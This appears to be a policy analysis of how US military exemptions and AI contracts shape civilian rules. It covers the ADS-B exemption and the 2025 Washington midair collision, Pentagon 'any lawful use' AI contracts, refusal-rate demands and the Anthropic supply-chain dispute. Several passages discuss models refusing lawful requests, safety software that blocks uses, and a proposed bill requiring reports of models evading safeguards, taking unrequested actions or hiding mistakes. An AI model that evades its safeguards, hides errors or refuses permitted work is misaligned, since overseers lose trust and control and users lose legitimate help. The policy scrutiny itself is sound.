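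Civilian airports had to wait for the military to rewrite its standard before they could switch to fluorine-free firefighting foam, even though Congress had already changed the civilian rule. In 2018 Congress gave the FAA three years to stop requiring fluorinated chemicals in the foam. At the deadline, the FAA told airports that they could use any foam that passed the Navy's fire tests, but no fluorine-free foam had yet passed, so airports still had to use fluorinated foam. A separate defence act had ordered the Navy to write a specification for fluorine-free foam, which it published in January 2023. The FAA accepted foam that met the specification, and the first product qualified later that year.

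The same act required the Pentagon to stop using the old foam on land by October 2024, but allowed it to extend the deadline by up to two years and exempted ships at sea. The Pentagon could therefore keep using a product that it had indirectly made compulsory for others.

This kind of spillover could occur with AI without any threat or contract dispute. If the Pentagon wrote the most detailed technical requirements for AI models, a civilian agency with few experts might copy them. The agency would then adopt the military's choices about refusals and monitoring along with its reliability tests.

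### Aircraft that do not broadcast their position

Since January 2020, aircraft in busy US airspace have had to broadcast their position, altitude and speed through a system called ADS-B Out. Other aircraft can pick up the signal if they carry an ADS-B In receiver, which the rules do not require.

ADS-B broadcasts are largely unencrypted, so anyone with a flight-tracking app can follow them. For this reason the FAA agreed in 2018 to exempt certain military aircraft, and Congress wrote an exemption into the defence act for fiscal 2019, according to Roll Call's *Army findings inject urgency into air safety bill talks* (2026). The act barred the government from requiring the equipment on the Pentagon's aircraft, according to the business aviation association NBAA (2019). The FAA's *Revision to Automatic Dependent Surveillance-Broadcast (ADS-B) Out Equipment and Use Requirements* (2019) then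 allowed aircraft with the equipment to turn it off during sensitive operations. This exception covered federal, state and local governments, so a concession to the armed forces also applied to some police flights.

One Army aviation brigade near Washington went further, with a standing procedure that barred crews from broadcasting on missions and from changing the setting in flight (McKenny, 2026, *Midair Collision Involving US Army PAT25 and PSA Airlines Flight 5342*). A crew with one sensitive stop therefore did not broadcast for the whole trip.

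On the evening of 29 January 2025, one of the brigade's Black Hawk helicopters hit an American Airlines jet about to land at Ronald Reagan Washington National Airport. All 64 people on the jet and the three soldiers in the helicopter died. The soldiers were on a training flight, an annual test of the pilot's skill with night vision goggles.

The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), an independent federal agency, investigated for a year. Its chair, Homendy (2026), told Congress in *On The NTSB Final Report on the DCA Midair Collision* that the Pentagon considered the flight sensitive because of its route and landing sites, so the helicopter did not have to broadcast. But about eight minutes before the collision, the crew switched to a mode that should have turned the broadcast on. They probably wanted to be visible near the airport, though the switch broke the brigade's procedure.

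It had no effect, because someone had set the equipment incorrectly. There was no record of the helicopter broadcasting since the Army fitted the device in April 2023, and seven others in the battalion had the same problem. The Army had no regular check that would have found the fault. The exemption probably helped hide it, since crews who rarely expect to broadcast have little reason to notice that they can't.

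**The exemption's role in the accident.** The investigators concluded that the missing broadcast did not contribute to the accident. Radar already gave the controller the helicopter's position, and the jet had no receiver that could pick up the signal. The U.S. House of Representatives' *Airspace Location and Enhanced Risk Transparency Act of 2026* (2026) restates the causes the NTSB found, mainly the FAA's decision to put a helicopter route so close to a landing path, its failure to act on warnings, and the habit of relying on pilots to see and avoid each other. Even a helicopter that kept to the route's maximum height over the river's eastern shore would have passed only about 75 feet below a jet on that landing path.

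The Army was at fault in other ways. It had not warned its pilots how far their altimeters could be off, and McKenny reports that the crew probably saw a reading 100 feet too low. It also took no part in the main programme for sharing safety data. FAA data for January 2018 to February 2025 include 348 occasions when a helicopter on the two routes came within 500 feet of an aeroplane, but the FAA had not used the data to track the risk before the accident.

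Receivers might have helped prevent the collision. In the NTSB's simulations, a receiver with spoken alerts would have warned the jet's crew 59 seconds before impact, rather than 19. The soldiers carried tablets that could have shown them the jet 48 seconds before impact, but they were probably too busy flying low in the dark to look. The lack of receivers was mainly a civilian failure. The NTSB had recommended them since 2008, but the FAA had not required them, according to CBS News' *Deal on stalled airline safety bill announced by Cruz*.

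It is therefore wrong to blame the military exemption for the 67 deaths, as politicians and news reports have come close to doing. The stronger objection is that the exemption could make future accidents more likely. Homendy explains that collision-avoidance systems using these signals work best if every aircraft broadcasts all the time. When few airliners could receive the signals, a helicopter that was not broadcasting made little difference to them. Once all airliners carry receivers, pilots will come to rely on them, and an aircraft that is not broadcasting will be more dangerous than before. An exemption can thus become more harmful as the civilian standard improves, even if the exemption's wording stays the same.

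After the crash the Pentagon agreed to make its aircraft broadcast their location, according to KSJD's *NTSB warns that defense bill could undermine aviation safety changes* (2025). The defence bill for fiscal 2026 then required military training helicopters near Washington to warn nearby aircraft of their presence, but let the defence and transport secretaries waive this for "national security interests", which it did not define. The secretaries had to tell Congress only about waivers longer than 30 days, according to Roll Call's *NDAA makes exceptions on DC military flight restrictions* (2025). Homendy called the provision a "safety whitewash". Congress passed the defence bill anyway, and the Senate approved a stricter bill, the ROTOR Act, the same month.

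The Pentagon first endorsed the ROTOR Act. Shortly before the House vote in February 2026, it withdrew its support, citing "significant unresolved budgetary burdens and operational security risks", as Fox 5 DC's *What is the ROTOR Act?* reports. The sponsors replied that the bill already exempted certain classified flights. The House voted 264 to 133 in favour, one vote short of the two-thirds its fast-track procedure required, so the Pentagon's reversal may well have decided the outcome.

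In April the House passed its own bill, the ALERT Act, by 396 votes to 10. It would give the military until 2031 to install collision-prevention equipment on its aircraft and would exempt some types, such as fighters and bombers, according to CBS News' *House passes aviation safety bill in response to deadly midair collision*. The NTSB had criticised an early draft but accepted that the amended bill would address its recommendations. The victims' families still preferred the Senate's version.

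| Measure | What it asks of military aircraft | Status in early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Defence act for fiscal 2026 | Training helicopters near Washington must warn nearby aircraft, unless two secretaries waive this | Law since December 2025 |
| ROTOR Act | Broadcast and carry receivers in busy airspace, with exemptions from broadcasting only for sensitive missions | Passed the Senate, failed in the House |
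| ALERT Act | Broadcast on non-sensitive missions and carry collision-prevention equipment by 2031, except for fighters, bombers, drones and other special mission aircraft | Passed the House |
| Compromise between the two chambers | Not yet agreed | Agreement in principle on civilian aircraft only |

The Army's investigation, made public in October 2026, was closer to the Senate's position. Its lead investigator recommended that Army aircraft carry receivers over large cities and broadcast around Washington and the busiest airports. According to Roll Call, the Army said it was carrying out the recommendations and had inspected the settings on all 3,585 of its helicopters. These are the Army's views, not the Pentagon's, but they weaken the claim that broadcasting on ordinary flights would endanger national security.

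On 17 November the two chambers agreed in principle that civilian aircraft required to broadcast must also carry receivers. Walsh (2026) reports in *Lawmakers Reach Deal on ADS-B In Mandate* that the military provisions were still under negotiation. Senator Ted Cruz, a sponsor of the ROTOR Act, said that only a "couple of details" remained with the House Armed Services Committee, but those details include the question that has divided the chambers since the crash. At the same event his co-sponsor, Maria Cantwell, insisted that military aircraft in shared airspace "must meet the same standards as everyone else" (KSL, *Congress agrees on civilian plane locator mandate*).

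The Army had planned to resume helicopter training near the airport in December. It postponed the flights after lawmakers and the NTSB objected, and now hopes to start in January, according to AVweb's *Army Delays Resumption of Helicopter Flights Near DCA*. The FAA, which must approve the flights, had not yet received a formal request. If Congress does not pass a bill before its term ends in early January 2027, both chambers will have to start again, and the 2019 exemption will remain in force.

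## What the Pentagon's directives and AI contracts say

The exemptions for weapons plants, drugs and aircraft were mostly in statutes and published regulations. The Pentagon sets its terms for AI mainly through internal memoranda and contracts, which officials can change faster and often keep secret. In January 2026 Hegseth ordered his department to put "any lawful use" language into every contract for AI services, and by May it had announced agreements with eight companies for "lawful operational use" on classified networks. OpenAI's contract also sets limits, but some of them add little to what the law and the Pentagon's own policy already forbid.

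### Earlier policies and what remains of them

The department adopted five ethical principles in 2020, under which its AI should be responsible, equitable, traceable, reliable and governable. "Equitable" meant taking deliberate steps to reduce unintended bias, such as a recognition system misidentifying some groups more often than others.

In October 2024 the Biden administration added a framework that prohibited some uses of AI by national security agencies. For example, agencies could not use AI to track people solely for exercising their constitutional rights. They also had to keep a human involved in the steps that inform and carry out a president's decision to use nuclear weapons.

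Directive 3000.09, on autonomous weapons, was still in force in mid-2026. OpenAI's contract of February 2026 cites the 2023 version by date, and in July Warren asked Hegseth whether he planned to modify it. The principles carry much less authority than they did, although Hegseth's January memorandum does not repeal them. In a speech at SpaceX on 12 January, Hegseth said that the days of "equitable AI" were gone and that responsible AI now meant "objectively truthful AI capabilities", used securely and within the law. Lopez's *War Department 'SWAT Team' Removes Barriers to Efficient AI Development* is the official account of the speech. Hegseth was attacking diversity policies, but the equitability principle he dismissed also covered ordinary statistical errors that a commander would want to avoid.

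It is less clear whether the 2024 framework's prohibitions still bind the Pentagon. President Trump revoked the Biden order behind the framework in January 2025 and told agencies to review the policies that followed from that order. In his memorandum, Hegseth told CDAO to bring all the department's existing AI guidance into line with his own strategy. Neither document mentions the framework.

### The memorandum of 9 January 2026

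Hegseth's memorandum to senior Pentagon leaders and commanders serves as the Department of War's AI strategy (Department of War, 2026). He describes military AI as a race in which "speed wins" and writes that "the risks of not moving fast enough outweigh the risks of imperfect alignment".

He does not define alignment. If he meant what AI developers mean by it, he was telling commanders to accept models that less reliably do what people intend. But he may have meant agreement between offices, since much of the memorandum is about slow bureaucracy. CDAO must measure how quickly the main projects deploy AI and report the results every month. The unclassified text also calls for measures of use, mission impact and objectivity, but not of errors or accidents.

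The CDAO must get suppliers' newest models to the military within 30 days of public release. Hegseth made this "a primary procurement criterion", so a developer that wants two more months to test its military version may lose the contract to a competitor that doesn't.

Because the 30 days start at public release, the developer should already have finished its checks for civilian users. The deadline mainly shortens the military's test and evaluation. A model that passes general safety tests may still misread military map symbols, so it needs separate testing for military use. Heidy Khlaaf of the AI Now Institute said such testing usually takes much longer than the schedules of the four 2025 contracts suggested. The department had also recently halved its operational test office.

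**Waivers.** A monthly "Barrier Removal Board", set up by the under secretary for research and engineering, may waive any requirement not in a statute. Hegseth lists test and evaluation among the possible "blockers", along with contracting, hiring and the security approvals software needs to run on a military network.

Federal law requires realistic operational tests before a major weapon enters full production, and the board cannot waive them. But a chatbot subscription is not a major weapon, so most of the rules for testing one are the department's own. Directive 3000.09 is also a department rule, not a statute, and the memorandum does not mention it or bar the board from waiving it.

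Such a board could make the department both faster and safer by removing duplicate paperwork. If a security review takes a year, staff may have to work with a model that is several generations old, or may paste their work into a public chatbot. But the board could also treat a necessary test as paperwork, and the memorandum gives it no criteria for telling them apart.

**Any lawful use.** Hegseth wrote that the department must use models "free from usage policy constraints that may limit lawful military applications". He gave the under secretary for acquisition and sustainment 180 days, until 8 July, to put standard "any lawful use" language into every contract for AI services.

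Hegseth's order puts pressure on the whole market of AI suppliers. Economic models of AI races suggest that developers find it easier to keep a limit when a common rule binds all their competitors. The order is also a common rule, but it makes limits harder to keep, because a developer with a stricter usage policy cannot sell to the Pentagon at all.

The order covers contract terms and does not mention what a model has been trained to refuse. Hegseth went further in his speech, promising not to use AI models "that won't allow you to fight wars".

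According to Defense One's *Grok is in, ethics are out in Pentagon's new AI-acceleration strategy* (2026), the strategy neither repeats nor rescinds the older policy on human control of weapons, so commanders may interpret it differently. Defense One calls that policy "meaningful human control", but the directive requires "appropriate levels of human judgment", which is a looser standard.

### What officials carried out

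The department has carried out the memorandum unevenly. Hegseth said in January that Grok would join GenAI.mil later that month, but it arrived on 31 August. OpenAI announced on 9 February that ChatGPT would join the platform, and it arrived the same day as Grok. Both took about seven months, although the department wants new models within 30 days. Both came from new suppliers, and updating a model that is already on the network may be faster.

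The department moved faster on contract terms. Albergotti (2026) reports in *How OpenAI got comfortable with the Pentagon using ChatGPT* that the department asked OpenAI to accept "all lawful uses" for the unclassified platform, which would stop the company from imposing its own restrictions. OpenAI had spent months considering whether its employees would accept the deal. The eight agreements for classified networks followed on 1 May, about two months before Hegseth's deadline. These deals show that the largest suppliers accepted some version of the clause, but not that the department has put it into every AI contract, as Hegseth ordered.

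When it announced the May agreements, the Pentagon cited the popularity of GenAI.mil as evidence of progress. More than 1.3 million staff had entered tens of millions of prompts in five months. Warren objected that these figures measure only how much people use AI, not how often the answers were right.

### What each supplier agreed to

OpenAI has published more of its terms than the other suppliers. It signed its agreement for classified networks on 27 February, hours after the Trump administration shut Anthropic out for refusing to drop its two prohibitions. OpenAI's *Our agreement with the Department of War* (2026) lists three "red lines": no mass domestic surveillance, no directing autonomous weapons, and no high-stakes automated decisions, such as those in a social credit system.

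The contract language that OpenAI quotes is more qualified. It lets the department use the system "for all lawful purposes", but the system may not control autonomous weapons on its own where "law, regulation, or Department policy requires human control". It also may not make other high-stakes decisions that need human approval under the same rules.

The original text on surveillance barred "unconstrained monitoring" of Americans' private information. Many people objected that this was too weak, and on 2 March OpenAI announced an added provision that the system "shall not be intentionally used for domestic surveillance of U.S. persons and nationals". The department accepts that this covers deliberate tracking with personal data it has bought. It also confirmed that its intelligence agencies, such as the National Security Agency, would need a separate agreement.

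OpenAI says it can enforce these limits in several ways:

- It hosts the model on cloud servers and does not install it on "edge" devices such as drones.
- It controls the "safety stack", meaning the software around the model that detects and blocks prohibited uses.
- Its own engineers and safety researchers, with security clearances, stay involved.
- It can terminate the contract if the government breaks it.

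This is more than Anthropic had for Claude Gov, whose two prohibitions were purely contractual. But none of the clauses OpenAI quotes gives it control of the safety stack. The blogger thezvi argues in *A Tale of Three Contracts* that such a clause matters because, without it, a promise of "all legal use" might forbid a developer from building a system to refuse lawful requests. The February amendment that The Intercept obtained has a section called "System Oversight", but the government redacted all of it.

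Google reached its own classified agreement in April. People with knowledge of the deal, cited in GigaLaw's *Google Contract Allows Pentagon to Use AI Tools for 'Lawful' Purposes*, say it allows "any lawful governmental purpose". Nearly 600 employees had urged the company to refuse such work, Engadget's *Google and the Pentagon sign classified deal* (2026) reports. The contract reportedly also states that Google does not intend its AI for domestic mass surveillance or autonomous weapons. TokenFeed, a minor news site relaying the Wall Street Journal, reports that it is unclear whether this statement is binding, and a seller's statement of intent is normally much weaker than a promise by the buyer.

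Less is public about the others. xAI agreed in February to put Grok on classified systems. Some of the companies in the May announcement mainly sell computing power or chips, so a model usage policy may not be the most important part of their contracts. Reflection, also in the announcement, had not yet publicly released a model.

| Supplier | Permitted use | Limits made public | Enforcement by the supplier |
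|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | "All lawful purposes" | Intentional domestic surveillance; directing weapons where the rules require human control; other decisions that require human approval | Hosting, safety software, staff and termination, by its own account |
| Google | "Any lawful governmental purpose" | A reported statement of intent on surveillance and autonomous weapons | Unclear |
| xAI and the other five | "Lawful operational use" | None announced | Not public |

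The Intercept found no oversight section in the documents it received about Google and xAI. This is weak evidence that neither company has one, because the government had not yet released their contracts for classified networks.

Toh and Mullins (2026) conclude in *The Pentagon Has a Big Tech Problem* that the newer deals appear to give the Pentagon more control over how it uses the models. Emil Michael, the department's chief technology officer, has defended this on grounds of reliability, telling a podcast that he needed a steady partner who would not "wig out in the middle", according to Mint's *US drafts strict guidelines for AI companies after Pentagon's clash with Anthropic*. If a developer could withdraw its model during a battle because it disagreed with a lawful order, the military would take a real risk by depending on that model.

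### Can a contract allow all lawful uses and still forbid some?

A contract like OpenAI's can be read in two ways. On the restrictive reading, the named limits are exceptions to the general permission, so the military may do anything lawful except what those limits rule out. Courts usually try to give every term some effect, and prefer a specific term to a general one when they conflict, which would support this reading. On the permissive reading, the named limits only restate existing law, so the military may do anything lawful. The Intercept takes this view, saying the deal ultimately allows any use the government considers legal.

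Neither reading fits the whole contract. Suppose the department buys phone location data and uses the model to identify Americans who attended a protest. Amodei worried that existing law may allow the government to buy and analyse such data. The March addition says the department understands the limit to prohibit deliberate tracking of Americans with purchased data. This would be pointless if it covered only illegal tracking, so the restrictive reading is stronger here. The government could still cite the words "consistent with applicable laws" at the start of the addition.

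However, the words "intentionally" and "deliberate" leave room for incidental surveillance. If analysts search the same data for foreign agents and the results include thousands of Americans, the department could say it had not set out to track them. Warren asked the Pentagon whether its contracts with the eight companies allow this kind of surveillance.

The permissive reading is stronger for weapons. Suppose a commander sends drones to an area for an hour to attack armoured vehicles, and an AI model chooses which vehicles to hit. The contract forbids this only where law, regulation or policy "requires human control". Warren notes that no US law prohibits lethal autonomous weapons. Directive 3000.09 requires appropriate human judgment, but the department could argue that the commander exercised it by choosing the area, the time and the type of target. The contract would then allow the attack,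 though it would still require rigorous testing of the system beforehand.

OpenAI replies that its cloud-only arrangement rules out fully autonomous weapons, which would need a model on the device. The Decoder's *The Pentagon-OpenAI-Anthropic fallout comes down to three words* points out that a drone could get targeting decisions from a server over a data link. An enemy might jam the link, so this would be a poor design for some missions, but running the model in the cloud does not by itself put a person in charge of those decisions.

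The companies' public language differs in a similar way. Anthropic asked for human "oversight" of autonomous weapons, while Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, wrote of human "responsibility" for the use of force. The Decoder's *OpenAI signs Pentagon deal for classified AI networks* notes that oversight has to happen before a weapon fires, while someone can be held responsible afterward.

**If the rules change.** OpenAI says its contract refers to the laws and policies on surveillance and autonomous weapons as they stand today, so the limits would still apply if the Pentagon loosened its rules. The quoted text only partly supports this. The sentence that requires testing cites Directive 3000.09 with its date, 25 January 2023, but the sentence about human control refers to "Department policy" without a date. The surveillance statutes have years in their names, such as the National Security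 Act of 1947, but Congress has amended them many times, and a reference to a statute normally includes its amendments.

Astral Codex Ten's *All Lawful Use* doubts that a court would apply the law as it stood when the contract was signed, and notes that the department can change many of the relevant rules itself. OpenAI could have avoided this problem by copying the current requirements into the contract in full. It may have done so in unpublished sections, since neither side had released the whole contract when The Intercept (2026) examined the deal in March.

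### The request for fewer refusals

The documents that mention "minimal refusal rates" matter because they concern the model itself, not just its terms of use. They describe a plan to test, evaluate and refine "OpenAI Mission Models" for "national security problem sets", but don't specify the problems. OpenAI and the Pentagon both deny agreeing to the phrase "minimal refusal rates".

There is some evidence that OpenAI and the Pentagon had agreed to the disputed text. The Intercept asked the Pentagon only for final contracts and told it to leave out drafts, and none of the documents it received is marked as a draft. The disputed text is from a version numbered P00003, and a separate paper that both sides signed on 6 February records OpenAI's agreement to that version.

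This does not prove that OpenAI signed the disputed text, because a draft and the final version could have had the same number. The Pentagon's denial is narrower than OpenAI's. The Pentagon said only that the phrase is not in any "active" contract with OpenAI, which would also be true if a later amendment had replaced it. The amendment of 27 February has the same heading about Mission Models, but the government redacted the text below it. The documents are therefore good evidence that the Pentagon asked for fewer refusals, but they do little to show that OpenAI agreed.

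It is also unclear which requests the Pentagon wanted the model to stop refusing. The consumer version of ChatGPT declined when The Intercept asked it to help rank targets for drone strikes. That refusal would be useless to a military that may lawfully carry out such strikes. The model might also refuse to answer a medic's question about nerve agents because the question resembles a request for help making them. Removing refusals like these would not necessarily make a model less safe in military hands.

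But a refusal rate does not distinguish mistaken refusals from justified ones, so a developer could meet a low target by training the model either to recognise legitimate military work or to comply with nearly everything. Khlaaf thinks the phrase probably refers to a model with few or no safeguards. A better contract would set one target for how often the model performs lawful test tasks and another for how often it declines unlawful ones.

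In February, OpenAI said it was unwilling to remove "key technical safeguards" and would not supply models without safety training. A model could meet both conditions and still refuse far fewer military requests than the public version does.

### OpenAI's July principles

On 8 July OpenAI published principles for its work with national security and law enforcement agencies. *Our approach to government and national security partnerships* (2026) says the principles apply to the company's existing Pentagon contract and are consistent with its earlier restrictions.

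The principles are stricter than the published contract in some ways. OpenAI will not support the use of its technology to retaliate against people for exercising their rights, to fabricate evidence, or to infer people's sensitive traits and use those traits against them. It also rules out automated decisions that someone meets the legal standard for arrest or surveillance.

The principles on weapons are looser than the February red line, which ruled out using OpenAI's technology to direct autonomous weapons. Much like Directive 3000.09, OpenAI now asks for "appropriate human judgment", which it says does not require a human decision on every action. People must decide the type of target, the area, the duration and the other conditions for using the system. The commander who sent drones to attack armoured vehicles might meet this standard. Targeting tools are "not categorically disallowed",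 though they need closer scrutiny.

Broadband Breakfast's *Pentagon Hand Caroline Zier Now Leads OpenAI's Limits on Military Artificial Intelligence* (2026) describes the principles as barring the military from using the technology to direct autonomous weapons. The principles are narrower and exclude systems that select and attack targets without appropriate human authorisation and limits set by people.

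This change is not clear evidence of military pressure. OpenAI attributes its new approach to changes in AI capabilities, safeguards and threats, and an outside national security expert, David Kris, advised it on the principles. The published contract had never banned autonomous weapons outright, so the principles may describe the existing deal more accurately than the red line did.

The principles are OpenAI's own policy and bind the Pentagon only if they are in its contract. OpenAI plans to build a kind of case law as it applies them. It promises to share those precedents within the company, subject to legal and security limits, but doesn't promise to share them with the public. It also accepts that in very sensitive settings its view of how customers use the model "may appropriately be limited". In February it had said its arrangement would let it independently verify that nobody crossed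 the red lines.

### From military contracts to civilian agencies

In March the General Services Administration (GSA), the federal purchasing agency, drafted a similar clause for civilian contracts. The clause would require AI companies to give the government an irrevocable licence to use their systems for all legal purposes, according to Reuters' *US draws up strict AI guidelines amid Anthropic clash, FT reports* (2026). The draft mirrored measures the Pentagon was considering for its own contracts.

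Such a clause could extend the effects of a military dispute to civilian agencies. If a developer's usage policy prohibited a lawful form of surveillance, a civilian agency could ignore the prohibition just as the Pentagon could. This would be spillover if the Pentagon's demand led to the clause. But the GSA and the Pentagon both answer to the White House, which may have wanted the same terms everywhere.

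After industry criticism, the GSA revised the draft in June and issued a final clause on 28 September, which applies to new solicitations from 19 October. Legal 500's *GSA Finalizes New AI Contract Clause* (2026) describes a much narrower rule about protecting government data. The rule applies when a language model is a material part of the purchase and handles government data directly. Companies keep ownership of their models, may not use government data to train models for other customers without permission, and must report security incidents within 72 hours.

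The final clause also brings a civilian standard into government contracts by linking subcontractors' duties to the National Institute of Standards and Technology's AI Risk Management Framework. The main changes listed by Legal 500 do not include the March licence for all legal purposes, but none of them would by itself stop the GSA from requiring one. The narrower scope is therefore not evidence that the GSA gave up the idea.

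### "Truth-seeking" models

The Pentagon wants fewer limits on how it uses AI, but it also places requirements on the models. On 20 October its head of contracting policy, John Tenaglia, issued guidance to help buyers apply President Trump's 2025 order against "woke AI". Under the order, models must answer factual questions truthfully, acknowledge uncertainty and avoid favouring ideological dogmas. Harper (2026) reports in *Pentagon issues guidance on AI procurements* that compliance is mandatory, although each part of the department may adapt the template contract language to its own purchases.

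Requiring models to admit uncertainty could make military AI safer, because an intelligence analyst should know when a model is guessing. The requirement on ideology is harder to apply, because someone must decide which of a developer's choices are ideological. Michael has complained about Anthropic's "policy bias" and said he did not want Lockheed Martin designing weapons with Anthropic's model. An official with this view might treat a refusal to help with surveillance as ideology, although the order covers partisan or ideological judgments in a model's outputs and does not mention refusals.

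Hegseth's memorandum had told CDAO to set benchmarks for objectivity by 9 April. Tenaglia's guidance instead tells buyers which documents to request from suppliers, and notes that a reseller may know less about a model than its developer. A document about how a developer trained its model is useful, but it does not replace testing the model's answers.

### What Congress has proposed

In October Senators Jim Banks, a Republican, and Kirsten Gillibrand, a Democrat, proposed the Insider Threat Reporting and Security Guidance Act. According to Vincent (2026), in *Bipartisan Senate bill would push DOD to expand its oversight*, the Pentagon would have to issue rules for companies with AI deals worth $100 million or more within 180 days of the bill's passage. The 2025 agreements would probably qualify if their $200 million ceilings count as their value.

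The companies would have to report who has access to their models' weights, the numerical values that determine how a model behaves. They would also have to report security breaches and any past cases in which a model evaded its safeguards or took actions nobody had asked for, and have to certify at least every 90 days that all this information was still accurate. They would have 72 hours to report a national security incident such as the theft of weights, and seven days to report a serious vulnerability or worrying behaviour by a model.

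The bill would give the Pentagon much better information about the models it already uses. If a developer found that its model had started hiding mistakes, the military would learn of it within about a week. But the bill mainly deals with risks from suppliers. In Vincent's account, it does not limit what the military may use a model for, and the reports would go to the Pentagon, not the public.

A bill on autonomous weapons or surveillance would address the dispute over usage policies more directly. OpenAI says it supports legislation on both. The Barrier Removal Board could not waive limits set by such a law, because it can waive only non-statutory requirements. Congress often puts military rules like these in its annual defence authorisation bill, so the 2027 bill is an obvious place for them.

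### What the documents cannot show

A contract shows what the parties agreed to, but not what a user typed on a classified network or what the user did with the answer. The Intercept's lawsuit produced more than 400 pages, many of them heavily redacted. The public record of smaller deals is also poor. Poulson, who reported a $3.5 million OpenAI contract with US Cyber Command, says public transparency around "other transaction" agreements is crumbling.

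Developers may not know much more than the public about how the military uses their tools. The Intercept recounts that when Bloomberg asked Amodei whether the military had used Anthropic's tools in an airstrike that killed Iranian schoolchildren, he said he did not know. OpenAI may know more, because its February amendment allows its engineers to work alongside military commands. But an engineer who helps one command set up the software will not see every request that other commands make.

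The most useful evidence would be logs of what users asked, records of which requests the model refused, and a list of the requirements the Barrier Removal Board has waived. The Pentagon's inspector general, the Government Accountability Office and some congressional committees have staff with the security clearances to examine these records. They could compare the logs with the contracts and publish the number of violations without revealing any particular operation.

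## What the court record of the Anthropic dispute shows

More is publicly known about the Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic than about most of its AI contracts, because the government had to file in court the record behind its decision. The record includes three months of emails between the negotiators and a four-page memorandum on why the government considered the company a supply chain risk.

Hegseth made two designations under different laws on 3 March 2026. On 27 August the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California struck one down as unlawful retaliation. On 25 September the U.S. Court of Appeals for the D.C. Circuit upheld the other by two votes to one in *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* (2026). For now, the Pentagon can keep Claude out of its own systems and its contractors' military work, but it cannot stop those contractors from using Claude elsewhere.

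### The talks and the ultimatum

When the Pentagon demanded "all lawful uses" during the GenAI.mil talks in autumn 2025, Anthropic agreed to drop all but two of its usage restrictions, those on lethal autonomous warfare and mass surveillance of Americans. The Pentagon therefore got most of what it wanted by bargaining, but the talks failed before the two sides signed new terms.

Amodei and Emil Michael, the under secretary who negotiated for the Pentagon, exchanged emails and draft contract language from 4 December to 4 March. Amodei wrote that Claude's training and testing showed it was not safe for either use. He said it could make grave mistakes in combat, and in surveillance it might collect more information about Americans than the user intended. On 15 January he explained that the limits came from Anthropic's knowledge of how its models fail, and that the company was not second-guessing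 how the Pentagon ran its operations. Anthropic also told the California court that giving up the limits would "contradict our deeply held values", an objection that a more reliable model would not remove.

According to Michael, Anthropic's leaders said at a meeting on 4 December that the Pentagon would have to call the company in real time for an exception to one of the two limits. This caused trouble later, because although Anthropic may have meant it as flexibility, Michael took it as a demand for "an approval role in the operational decision chain", as an officer in the middle of an attack probably would have too.

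Hegseth met Amodei on 24 February. The ruling's only detailed account of the meeting comes from Anthropic's head of policy, Sarah Heck, but the government did not dispute it. Hegseth praised Claude's "exquisite capabilities", called the company's concerns "understandable", and did not suggest the model was insecure. He then set the deadline of 5 p.m. on 27 February and threatened either to designate the company a supply chain risk or to use the Defense Production Act to compel it to supply Claude.

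The two threats are hard to reconcile, because the first implies that Claude is a danger the military must remove, and the second that it is so important the military must have it. Even if Hegseth thought Claude was valuable without the limits and risky with them, a government that suspected a company of sabotage would hardly force it to keep supplying software.

Amodei refused in a public statement on 26 February, writing that Anthropic "cannot in good conscience" give the Pentagon the access it wanted.

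### The orders and the paperwork

At 3:47 p.m. on 27 February, before the deadline had passed, President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology. Agencies such as the Pentagon had six months to phase it out. A little over an hour later, Hegseth posted on X that he was directing his department to designate the company a supply chain risk, and that no contractor, supplier or partner of the military "may conduct any commercial activity with Anthropic". Taken literally, this would bar a company that sold boots to the Army from using Claude even to answer emails from civilian customers.

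Civilian agencies began to comply the same day. The federal housing finance regulator announced it was ending all use of Anthropic's products, and the State Department told staff to cancel everything with the company. On 28 February the Nuclear Regulatory Commission turned down a request to use Claude.

Michael's memorandum giving the justification is dated 2 March, one business day after Hegseth's post. He wrote that Anthropic could disable Claude or change its behaviour during a military operation. He also objected to the company's contract terms, the "approval role" he believed it wanted, its "increasingly hostile manner through the press", and a question one of its executives had raised about the use of Claude in an operation.

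Hegseth signed the formal determinations the next day. Anthropic received notice on 4 March, but states in its appeal brief that one of the determinations did not reach it until 19 March (Anthropic, 2026). On the morning of 4 March, Michael had sent Amodei new contract language and written, "I think we are very close here."

### "An adversary" and "any person"

The two laws let the Pentagon exclude a supplier from contracts and subcontracts because of supply chain risk. Both require the secretary to find in writing that this is necessary to protect national security and that no less intrusive measure is reasonably available. Congress defined the risk differently in each law.

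| | 10 U.S.C. § 3252 | 41 U.S.C. § 4713 |
|---|---|---|
| Who may use it | The Pentagon | Federal agencies generally |
| Source of the risk | "An adversary" | "Any person" |
| What that party may do | "Sabotage, maliciously introduce unwanted function, or otherwise subvert" a system | "Sabotage, maliciously introduce unwanted function, extract data, or otherwise manipulate" a product |
| Notice to the supplier | The statute does not require it in advance | In advance, unless an urgent national security interest justifies a delay |
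| Where a supplier can sue | An ordinary federal trial court | The D.C. Circuit |
| Result for Anthropic | Unlawful | Lawful, by two votes to one |

Congress wrote § 3252 after the Senate committee behind it warned of counterfeit parts and malicious code in military systems. It passed § 4713 in 2018 as part of the Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act, using "manipulate" where § 3252 has "subvert". "Manipulate" can be more neutral, since a pilot manipulates an aircraft's controls without meaning harm. That difference in wording largely decided the statutory claims in the two cases, but not the free speech claims.

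### Why the first designation failed

Michael had argued that Anthropic's restrictive terms gave it an "operational veto", and that this met the definition in § 3252. Judge Rita Lin of the California court disagreed. She reasoned that an adversary who sabotages or subverts a system acts covertly, whereas Anthropic had stated its terms openly and argued for them in public. In her view, insisting on a contract clause or asking awkward questions does not make a vendor an adversary.

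Lin also found that the Pentagon had skipped the safeguards in the law. Hegseth had to tell Congress which less intrusive measures he had considered and why they would not work, but he discussed none in his letters to the committees. The department's regulations require a risk assessment from the under secretary for intelligence, but the assessment came from Michael, who was negotiating with Anthropic at the time.

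The government also changed its reasons during the case. On 17 March Michael told the court that Anthropic might alter Claude or shut it off during an operation. His next declaration, a week later, dropped this claim and discussed only the risk that a future version might contain hidden changes. This shift and the rushed paperwork persuaded Lin that the stated reasons were a pretext.

The judge concluded that the government had violated the First Amendment by punishing Anthropic for its public criticism, and the Fifth Amendment by denying it a chance to respond. Hegseth's ban on all business between Anthropic and military contractors was the easiest part to decide. The government admitted that no statute authorised the ban but refused to withdraw it.

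Lin rejected Anthropic's separate claim that the president had exceeded his constitutional powers, and her ruling still allowed the Pentagon to lawfully end its contracts with the company.

### Why the second designation survived

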